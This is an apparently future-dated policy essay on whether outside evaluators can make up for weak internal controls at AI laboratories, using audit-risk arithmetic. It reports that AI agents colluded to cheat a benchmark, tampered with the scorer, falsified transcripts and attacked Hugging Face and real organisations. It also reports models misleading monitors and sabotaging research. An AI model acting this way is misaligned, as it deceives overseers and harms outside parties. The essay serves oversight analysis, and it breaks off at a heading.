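Outsiders contributed most after the attack on Hugging Face was over. METR and Redwood Research published their unpaid investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The summary describes about 1,200 agents, each in its own closed environment, using the message board to help one another cheat between 7 and 13 July. More than 50 had posted within a few hours of the first message. Within four hours agents had found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym, then spent days trying to make the results look legitimate.

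The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this, and about 700 agents took part. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only publicly available model involved, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Most of the rest came from OpenAI's internal research model.

The outsiders and OpenAI explain the agents' reasons differently. OpenAI's report presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal the test answers. Greenblatt and his colleagues read the reasoning that agents wrote before joining the attack, and found that the most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so as to trick or tamper with it. Some agents did want answers to particular tasks, and others wanted credentials or computing resources to share.

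A laboratory that thinks its agents are only trying to get the answers might hide the answers and consider the problem solved. If agents try to deceive whatever grades them, the scoring software and the records of each run are also targets, and the laboratory needs to protect them too.

The investigators also examined those records and found that in more than 96 transcripts, over 7 per cent of those they had, agents had deliberately produced false output so that the transcript misrepresented what had happened. All the examples were simple trials that a reader could easily spot. Agents also tried to alter past records, but the investigators did not see them succeed with the original transcripts, and found that the deception rarely seemed aimed at people rather than the scorer. These findings are reassuring, and more believable from an outsider than from OpenAI, which says much the same in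 its own report.

The investigation does not help determine whether basic security failed, however, because its agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got, and how well the company investigated and responded. It also concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so it did not examine the warnings of May and June. OpenAI is the public's only source on the 27 June alarm and the decision to let the test continue. The company deserves some credit for publishing an embarrassing detail, but the METR and Redwood report contains no outside confirmation of its account, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

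Anthropic's September account has a similar strength and weakness. Anthropic's own staff corrected the July explanation. The company has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 run so that others can check its reading. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. METR's 5 November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is separate from this investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

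METR had asked for something broader in July. According to The Decoder, it wanted AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including why the agents acted as they did and how training had contributed. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations. At OpenAI, such a log could have recorded May's forbidden connections and June's alarm together, giving the leaders who restarted the tests on 7 July a reason to wait.

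## How much risk outside checking can remove when internal controls are weak

Financial auditors who find weak controls at a client do more testing of their own. They have a formula for how much more, which is a natural starting point for asking whether an outside evaluator could make up for a laboratory's poor security:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States, defines the terms. A misstatement is an error or fraud in the accounts, and a material one is big enough to matter to readers. In the PCAOB's *AS 1101*:

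- audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement
- inherent risk is how prone an item in the accounts is to material misstatement, before considering any controls
- control risk is the risk that the company's own controls will not prevent or detect the misstatement in time
- detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it too

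Suppose an outsider checks a laboratory's test environments for open routes to the internet. Suppose also, for illustration, that half the environments would have such a route if engineers took no precautions, that the laboratory's controls miss 20 per cent of those routes, and that the outsider misses 40 per cent of the ones that remain. Then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04, so 4 per cent of the environments have an open route that nobody has found. If the controls weaken until they miss 80 per cent, the outsider must cut its own miss rate to 10 per cent to keep the total at 4 per cent (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04). If every item the outsider examines has the same chance of revealing a flaw, it must examine about two and a half times as many items to do this.

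The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, has a worked table of this kind. It splits detection risk between the auditor's detailed tests and other procedures. One case allows an overall risk of 5 per cent, with inherent risk at its maximum and no help from the other procedures. The detailed tests may then miss half of the misstatements that reach them if the company's controls miss only 10 per cent, but only 5 per cent if the controls catch nothing. The PCAOB warns that the formula does not include every factor. The International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200* likewise treats these risks as matters of professional judgement that cannot be measured precisely.

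A kind of substitution is therefore normal in financial auditing. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, an auditor may often choose to test the accounts directly rather than rely on a company's controls. Where the necessary controls are missing or ineffective, the auditor must set control risk at the maximum. In the illustration above, maximum control risk would mean that the laboratory's controls stop nothing. The outsider could still keep the result at 4 per cent by missing no more than 8 per cent of the open routes.

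### What the formula leaves out

Audit risk is the risk of a wrong opinion, which is different from the risk of a break-in. In the first illustration, 10 per cent of the environments have an open route when the outsider arrives, and 40 per cent do after the controls weaken. The outsider's extra work keeps readers of the report as well protected as before, but agents have a way out of four times as many environments until the outsider finds the routes and the laboratory closes them.

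This delay matters less in finance, because a company can correct its accounts before it publishes them. A laboratory cannot undo a break-in, so even a perfect search in July would have come too late for the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked in April.

The interval between checks matters as much as their quality. Suppose, for illustration, that a route opens the day after an outsider's visit, and that each day there is a 1 per cent chance that an agent finds it. If the outsider returns after 90 days and never misses an open route, the chance that the outsider finds the route before an agent does is 0.99 to the power of 90, or about 40 per cent. With weekly visits it would be 93 per cent. Embedded evaluators therefore have an advantage over those who visit once a quarter, but an automatic test that the laboratory runs every night would do better than either.

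The formula also treats the company's controls and the auditor's tests as separate, but the tests often depend on the controls. The PCAOB warns that when a significant amount of the information exists only electronically, the auditor may be unable to design tests of the accounts that provide enough evidence by themselves. The quality of the evidence then usually depends on the company's controls over that information, so the auditor has to test those controls.

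Nearly all the evidence about what an agent did is electronic, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of theirs. An outsider may therefore miss more at a laboratory with poor logging, even though, under the formula, its miss rate must fall to offset weak controls. In the first illustration, if control risk rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the outsider's miss rate rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the resulting risk is 0.24, six times what it was.

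A more thorough audit can reduce some of the risk from weak internal controls, but auditors cannot examine logs that the laboratory never kept. Brundage and colleagues recommend their higher assurance levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners.

### Looking for six runs among 141,006

Anthropic's first review provides real numbers for estimating how likely an outsider is to find a rare failure. The three incidents it found involved six of 141,006 test runs, four of them against the same company. If an outsider reads *n* runs chosen at random from a total of *N*, and *k* of them are bad, the chance of including at least one bad run is approximately

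1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

For a sample of 10,000 runs, this comes to 36 per cent. (Counting each incident as a single run would give only 20 per cent, and the outsider would need about 29,000 runs for an even chance.)

| Runs read at random | Chance of including at least one of the six | Chance of including a run from all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 15,400 | 50% | 0.4% |
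| 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 70,500 (half) | 98% | 23% |

One bad run may be enough to start a wider search, so the middle column is the better measure of whether the outsider would have raised the alarm. The last column matters to the victims, because the laboratory can warn them only if it knows its model attacked them.

Reading 10,000 runs would also take one person about 42 working weeks, at an illustrative ten minutes each. Ten minutes is optimistic for transcripts like the six bad ones, each of which recorded many hours of work. If readers failed to recognise one bad run in four, again as an illustration, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 10,000 would fall from 36 to 28 per cent.

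Auditors use small samples successfully because they usually look for more common failures. In one PCAOB example, an auditor checks 60 items for departures from a required procedure, finds none, and may reasonably conclude that the true rate of departures is at most 5 per cent. A sample of 60 from Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 1 in 390 chance of including a bad one.

#### Searching where the trouble is likely to be

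Outsiders can do much better by choosing what to read than by sampling at random. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item that they cannot justify leaving to a sample, and suggests dividing the rest into groups of similar items. For hacking tests, an outsider could start by reading every run in which the model contacted an address outside the test.

In Anthropic's wider search, Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts, out of 481 million, that showed signs of internet access. It found all four known incidents again, which involved seven runs. A random sample of the same size would have had only about a 13 per cent chance of including any of those runs. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the targeted search, because finding known incidents again is weak evidence of how many unknown ones it missed.

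Any search also depends on having the right records. The PCAOB notes that an auditor who samples recorded items cannot discover items that the company left out. Anthropic's January run was not among the 141,006, so an outsider who read them all would not have found it. It would have been better to start with a separate record, such as a list of every test the company had paid for or every machine it had rented, and compare it with the transcripts.

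#### Testing the control instead of the runs

A small share of runs at Anthropic ended in a break-in, but the failure may have affected a much larger share of the test environments. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory uses 50 environments and five of them have an open internet connection. An outsider who picks ten at random and tries to open a website from each has a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one open connection. The outsider can do this test in an afternoon, before any model runs.

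The PCAOB requires auditors who want evidence that a control works to test it directly, not infer it from finding no errors in the accounts. By the same reasoning, a laboratory cannot conclude that its environments are sealed just because nobody has found a break-in. The PCAOB treats asking staff as the weakest test of a control, never enough alone, and carrying out the control again as the strongest. An outsider who only asked Anthropic whether the environments were sealed would have received an honest but wrong answer, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection.

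### Checks that miss the same flaws

Suppose a laboratory and an outside checker each miss 10 per cent of flaws. If they miss them for unrelated reasons, only 1 per cent of flaws get past both. But if 30 per cent of each one's misses have a shared cause that defeats both checks, 3 per cent of flaws get past both for that reason alone. The remaining misses overlap only by chance, which adds about 0.5 per cent (7 per cent of 7 per cent), for a total of about 3.5 per cent.

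Adding a third check with the same weakness would only reduce this to about 3 per cent, whereas three independent checks would let through 0.1 per cent. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example, with ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they always failed together.

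Dung and Mai recommend often giving priority to alignment techniques that fail for different reasons, even over more reliable ones. Their advice also applies to choosing an evaluator. In the illustration above, an outsider who misses 30 per cent of flaws for reasons unrelated to the laboratory's would leave 3 per cent undetected. That is slightly better than the result with the outsider who misses only 10 per cent but shares some of the laboratory's blind spots.

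The 2026 incidents had shared causes. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, so both of their checks began from a false belief. Irregular's customers also shared a weakness. A commentary in SC Media reports that OpenAI had disclosed an incident, separate from the Hugging Face attack, in a test run with Irregular. A model attacked a real website because its address matched that of a fictional target. Irregular later said that its customers' public disclosures all went back to the same underlying issue. If two laboratories had compared their results from Irregular, both sets would have come from the same faulty setup.

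Internal and outside checks could also fail together because both rely on AI reviewers. Anthropic used Claude to review Claude's transcripts, and the outside investigators at OpenAI also left much of their analysis to AI agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about using AI models to write, defend and test software, cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as they become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. A model's reasoning could mislead an outsider's AI reviewer, as the Mythos 5 transcript misled some of Anthropic's monitors.

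### If the laboratory relaxes

Outside checking can also change how hard a laboratory works. Suppose the laboratory's controls miss 20 per cent of flaws, and an outsider then catches 40 per cent of those. If the laboratory repairs everything the outsider finds before it does harm, 12 per cent of the flaws remain. The benefit shrinks if managers put less effort into their own controls because someone else is looking. These figures are all illustrative:

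| Flaws the laboratory's controls miss once the outsider arrives | Flaws left after both checks |
|---|---|
| 15% | 9% |
| 20% (no change) | 12% |
| 25% | 15% |
| 33% | 20% |
| 40% | 24% |

Without the outsider, 20 per cent of flaws would have remained. If the laboratory's own miss rate rises to 33 per cent, it loses the whole benefit of the outside check. Above that rate, it is less safe than it was before the check, even though it would have a favourable report.

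The break-even point comes sooner if the laboratory does not act on all of the outsider's findings. If it fixes only half of them in time, the share of flaws the outsider effectively catches falls from 40 per cent to 20. Then 16 per cent of flaws remain if the laboratory maintains its own checks, and the benefit disappears once the laboratory's own miss rate reaches 25 per cent. This is a realistic problem even where the law requires an audit, since Illinois lets laboratories ignore an auditor's recommendations.

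Laboratories might also work harder, as in the first row of the table. Anthropic found its January incident while preparing material for METR, which fits this possibility. The arithmetic shows how much relaxation would be too much, but not whether a company will relax or work harder. The measured behaviour of audited firms in other industries is a better guide to that.

### Substitutes and complements

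These calculations allow a more exact meaning for the two words at the centre of the dispute. Let *m* be the share of flaws that the laboratory's controls miss, and *c* the share of those that outside checking catches and the laboratory repairs before they do harm. The share that remains is

*m* × (1 − *c*)

Outside checking is a substitute for the laboratory's own controls if the laboratory can let its miss rate, *m*, rise and still have no more flaws left than it had without the outsider. The highest *m* it can allow is its old miss rate divided by (1 − *c*), which is why the 20 per cent miss rate above could rise to 33 per cent. Outside checking is a complement if improving the laboratory's controls removes more flaws with the outsider present than without.

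If the share of missed flaws that an outsider catches, *c*, is fixed, outside checking reduces the benefit of better internal controls, whereas a complement would increase it. Suppose better controls cut the laboratory's miss rate from 20 to 10 per cent. Without an outsider, the number of flaws remaining in every 100 falls from 20 to 10. With an outsider who catches 40 per cent of what the laboratory misses, it falls from 12 to 6, so the same improvement removes 6 flaws instead of 10.

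The case for calling outside checking a complement to internal controls depends on *c*, the outsider's catch rate, rising when the controls improve. Logging is the clearest example. Suppose better logs reduce the laboratory's own miss rate from 25 to 20 per cent and raise the outsider's catch rate from 10 to 40 per cent. Without an outsider, the better logs remove 5 flaws in every 100. With one, they remove 10.5, because the share of flaws that both miss falls from 22.5 to 12 per cent. The laboratory could not rely on the outsider instead of improving its logs, since it would still miss 22.5 per cent of flaws, compared with 20 per cent using good logs alone.

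Both definitions can apply at once. If the outsider catches 30 per cent of flaws even with the poor logs, 17.5 per cent remain, so the laboratory could skip the better logs and still be safer than it would be with good logs and no outsider. Yet with the outsider in place, installing the better logs would remove 5.5 flaws per 100, slightly more than the 5 they would remove without one. Proving that audits make controls more valuable therefore does not prove that a laboratory could not cut them.

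For outside checking to work as a substitute, several things have to hold together:

- The outsider finds the flaw before an agent does.
- The outsider's misses have different causes from the laboratory's.
- The laboratory repairs what the outsider finds.
- The outsider can do all this without the control that the laboratory wants to cut.

The last condition is the hardest to meet for basic security. A laboratory may lose little by dropping a second manual reading of transcripts because METR will read them anyway. But if it stops recording network connections, both the laboratory and the outside reviewer lose their means of noticing an escape.

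Outside checking can complement internal controls only if the laboratory keeps records that an outsider can use and gives the outsider access to them. SC Media's commentary proposes a dated record of every test run, listing the version of the environment, the network rules actually in force, the permitted targets and the safeguards on the model. If someone later found a fault in an environment, the tester could tell every customer whose runs had used that environment. Without such records, someone has to reconstruct the history by hand, and the necessary logs may no longer exist.

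## What outside evaluators of AI laboratories have been able to see and change

Laboratories have rarely said in public that they fixed something because an outside evaluator found it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examined 179 published findings that met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86 per cent, the study found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

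### From 1,120 findings to 25 documented responses

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings, and the researchers kept 211 for closer study. Each had to be adverse, come from empirical work, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe a possible safety hazard as defined in developers' own public safety frameworks. The last criterion made it harder for a company to dismiss a finding by disputing what counts as a hazard. Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

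A response counted if the company had described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly credited the finding. For example, if an evaluator reported that a model would explain how to disable a power plant's safety system, adding a filter would count only if the company credited the report. Only promising to keep improving would not count.

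The 86 per cent, or 154 of 179 findings, is the share that companies have not acknowledged, and the share they ignored could be much lower. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about repairs, since describing a fix may help an attacker and an admission may be awkward in court. If they quietly fixed half of the 154, they acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57 per cent. To have acted on 90 per cent, they would have had to fix about 136 of the 154 without saying so. That is possible, but supporters of outside evaluation who assume it are counting repairs that the companies have not claimed to have made.

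The count also leaves out flaws that evaluators reported privately and never published. Laboratories may well fix those more often, because the evaluators are usually working with them at the time. But a company may credit an outsider with a discovery its own staff had already made, and an announced safeguard may not work.

Repair rates, even rough ones, affect how far a laboratory could rely on outsiders. In the earlier illustration, an outsider caught 40 per cent of the flaws that a laboratory missed. If the laboratory repaired only 14 per cent of those in time, the outsider would effectively catch 5.6 per cent. Suppose the laboratory's own controls had missed 20 per cent of flaws before the outsider arrived. A rise in that miss rate to about 21 per cent would cancel the outsider's whole benefit. If the laboratory repaired 57 per cent in time, the miss rate would have to rise to about 26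 per cent to do so. Repair rates for containment flaws may be higher, because closing an open network connection is much easier than retraining a model.

Governments have also done little with the findings. The Belfer Center study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The LessWrong essay against evaluators expresses the belief that no outside evaluation had ever led anyone to block, delay or restrict a model before release. The 25 documented responses count against the broader view that outside evaluators change nothing, but they may concern models already on the market, so they don't settle whether the essay is right.

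### A case that led to repairs

OpenAI has credited government evaluators with findings that led to security improvements. The access it gave them helps explain why. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that UK AISI had been attacking its safeguards against biological misuse since May, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The work continued between product launches, and the institute received things that ordinary users never see:

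- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not made public
- versions of the models with some of their guardrails removed
- the company's internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous use
- the option of having some safeguards switched off

A tester who sees only a system's responses can tell which requests it refused and which it answered. If the tester can also read the monitor's reasoning, they can see why a dangerous request got through and look for others like it. Switching off one safeguard lets them test whether the next one works by itself.

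OpenAI chose to publicise this collaboration, so it is probably one of the better ones. It also concerned safeguards against people misusing a model, and these would not have kept OpenAI's own agents inside a test environment.

### Little time and uneven access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which Casper also co-wrote, says that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what counts as appropriate.

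Evaluators' access can differ between laboratories even within one study. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The evaluators could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. A model may behave well because it has recognised the test, and its written reasoning is one of the few places where an evaluator might notice this. Good behaviour was therefore harder to interpret in GPT-5 than in Claude.

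An evaluator can also decline to give an opinion. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its past assessments, includes Claude Opus 4.6, for which Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment". Anthropic still released the model in February 2026. Apollo may have been right to decline, but no rule made the release depend on its approval.

Laboratories still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* covers every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that laboratories publish about new models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68 per cent were internal. There were few outside evaluators, and several laboratories used the same ones, so one evaluator's blind spot could affect several laboratories' results. Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting of outside audits was inconsistent and, by some analyses, in decline.

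### Six days for the Hugging Face investigation

The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face saw unusually sensitive records but had very little time to read them. They had six days on site. OpenAI had at first offered only two, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts, judging by the share in which they reported deliberate false output. If all three had read for eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript.

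So they relied on AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' reports were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also acknowledged a lack of good ways to understand what AI agents are doing, and what they are aiming for, when many work together.

With more time on site, the investigators could have checked more of the agents' work by hand. They would still have lacked the necessary methods, and the agreed scope would still have excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the early warnings.

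### What OpenAI's four assessors may see

Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, give four organisations narrower access on different terms. The table combines OpenAI's terms, as thezvi quotes them, with what the assessors have said.

| Assessor | Task | What OpenAI provides | Main limits |
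|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | OpenAI may withhold material on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of training and tests, monitoring records | One training run; a broader check of OpenAI's monitors still needs an agreed scope |
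| Transluce | Spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, approved researchers | May not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

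Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

#### METR's larger proposal

METR had asked for much more in October. It proposed to analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. If a developer penalises a model for visible misconduct, the model may learn to hide misconduct rather than stop, and a record with few incidents would then offer little reassurance. METR also proposed to study whether agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI speeds up the company's own research.

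For its independent experiments, METR ideally wanted access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as Mother Jones quotes the proposal. That access would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

OpenAI agreed to part of this. METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the selected training run and the access agreed for that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's plan for a broad survey of misalignment.

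The largest training run is a sensible place to start, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had learned in training to probe outside systems. METR could notice similar behavior in the run it examines. But if the next incident begins in a smaller run or an ordinary test, METR may never see the records.

#### Talking to staff

Employees can tell an assessor which documents are out of date and which alarms everyone ignores. They "help you find your blind spots", said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in an NPR report. By her reading, only two of the four assessors may talk to employees, and none can read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work.

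Apollo can suggest which OpenAI employees it wants to speak to, but OpenAI must approve them before any substantive conversation. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before going further. Someone with a complaint about OpenAI therefore could not discuss it with Apollo without the company's knowledge.

Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from these conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but if the logs are missing too, the public may never learn that the monitor was switched off.

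#### What reaches the public

OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports a similar promise about access to data, which OpenAI may withhold for legitimate reasons but not to avoid embarrassment. If OpenAI gave security as the reason, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the real reason was embarrassment.

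METR's Frontier Risk Report shows why readers need to know where material is missing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that METR removed some of the supporting context without marking each omission. The paper recommends publishing detailed reports at least quarterly and guaranteeing that developers cannot block findings. It also considers letting developers withdraw from an assessment, which might persuade more companies to take part but could also let a company suppress a damaging report entirely.

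OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is one of seven principles it set out in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, because publishing it before the repair would help attackers. It is less reasonable for a finding that staff ignored an alarm, because the company cannot patch that and the public could benefit from knowing at once.

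#### How far this falls short

OpenAI says that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with embedded evaluators. It told NPR, in a statement republished by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

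Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step but does not claim to have everything it needs. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers employee-level access, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide, necessary for a truly independent assessment. Training data, for instance, can show whether a model passed a test because the developer trained it to. OpenAI has at least let Apollo describe the limits publicly, so readers can account for them.

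More seriously, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. Under the announced terms, none of them will examine how OpenAI isolates its test networks or how on-call staff handle an alarm, both of which failed before the attack on Hugging Face. METR's second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, would come closest if METR and OpenAI agree on a scope. For now, OpenAI has no reason to relax its basic security because of the assessors, since they will not examine it.

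METR's team at Anthropic has wider access, but Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's programme will create meaningful oversight.

### Who pays, and who else does business with the laboratory

Anthropic chose Accenture, a business partner, as its first embedded evaluator. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture followed in March with Cyber.AI, a security product that runs on Claude. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, Accenture also projected that its work with its main AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would more than double in the coming year.

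Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, but Accenture's commercial interest in Claude may be a bigger problem than the fee. Accenture helps to sell Claude and has built a workforce around it, so a report that made companies afraid to use Claude could hurt Accenture too. Faculty's evaluators may still report honestly, and Accenture would damage its own reputation if it hid a danger that later became public. Readers of a favourable report will still have to wonder how Accenture would have handled an unfavourable one.

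The contract is not exclusive. ITPro reported that Anthropic said it would add other evaluators and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers. With more clients, Accenture would depend less on any one laboratory. But if it also sold consulting built on each laboratory's models, it would have the same conflict of interest with all of them.

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed the open letter on embedded evaluators. The letter rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A fixed fee would satisfy that condition. But the letter also sets conditions on ownership and other business, and a joint business group with thousands of trained staff is significant business in any ordinary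 sense.

METR avoids this conflict by refusing payment for its assessments. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it uses its own funds for its work at Anthropic. It does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units companies use to meter model use. It also needs the companies' cooperation. METR produced 12 of its 15 listed evaluation reports in partnership with a developer. The other three concerned Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. A laboratory that disliked METR's conclusions could offer it less access next time.

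David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other attacks on evaluators concern their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. METR's awkward finding in November about the speed of Anthropic's research is some evidence that these ties have not made it lenient, but it is only one report, and personal loyalties are harder to disclose and measure than a contract.

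Goodfire's position at OpenAI is less clear. thezvi thinks its work looks much like contracting, since it will help OpenAI's researchers debug their models. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that helps to fix a model may struggle to judge it impartially.

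Anthropic says that in the long term it wants evaluators to be paid from a common fund. This would stop a laboratory from paying its own examiner, but it would not necessarily bring in a wider range of examiners. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources already provides much of the disclosed funding, and that some evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help to assess. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. A common fund could still concentrate oversight in this way if the same few donors decided who received the money.

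### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who help outside investigators may also be risking their jobs. By the time OpenAI announced its four assessors, it had dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had all been closely involved with the outside report on Hugging Face. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside evaluators.

thezvi reports that the stated reason for dismissing the three was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether that justified the dismissals.

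The researchers have commented publicly on OpenAI's promise of employee-like access for outside auditors. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in what they could examine. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all when Altman had already made that promise. Korbak called it "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI describes the November agreements as a first phase and says the relationships will deepen.

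The researchers may have broken a rule about information, and OpenAI may also have retreated from its promise. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the three shared and what they were allowed to share. Either way, thezvi expects other employees to be more cautious about talking to assessors. OpenAI's list of approved staff could reduce that fear a little, because the company would find it harder to punish somebody for a conversation it had authorised, but employees who aren't on the list don't have that protection.

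### What an evaluation can establish

Even with employee-level access and independent funding, evaluators would still have immature methods. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this problem in its title. The AI companies and outside evaluators who spoke to NPR said the science is far from being able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

Anka Reuel called AI evaluation "a mess". She said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that more complex systems introduce "a lot more sources of variance".

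The Hugging Face attack illustrates her point, because a test of any one of OpenAI's agents alone would not have revealed what hundreds of them would do together. An evaluator can ask a chatbot the same question 100 times and count the bad answers. An agent's behavior also depends on its tools, its permissions and the network around it, so the evaluator has to vary those too. When many agents share a server, each can also change what the others do.

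Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, said that a model's power, its purpose and the people who can use it all affect the outcome. Good results for a public product are therefore weak evidence about the version a laboratory runs internally with safeguards off.

A tester who breaks through a safeguard has found a real flaw, even if the tester has missed others. The laboratory can repair it, and the tester can try the same attack again. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described evaluation to NPR as part of a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a release decision. A second test can show that the repair stops that attack, but not that it would stop a different one.

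Reassuring results also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, Apollo Research judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as capable of scheming and as inclined to scheme as other recent models, and was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe by scheming. About two months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which Apollo found was better than its predecessors at sabotaging AI research, with nearly perfect scores that beat the human baselines. Because those scores left little room for improvement, Apollo would need a harder test to measure how much more capable the next model was.

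## How outside audits have performed in other industries

AI evaluation is too new to show how companies behave after years of outside checking, but factories, listed companies and manufacturers have been audited for longer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in which researchers changed the audit rules for a random half of the companies and measured the effect.

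### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

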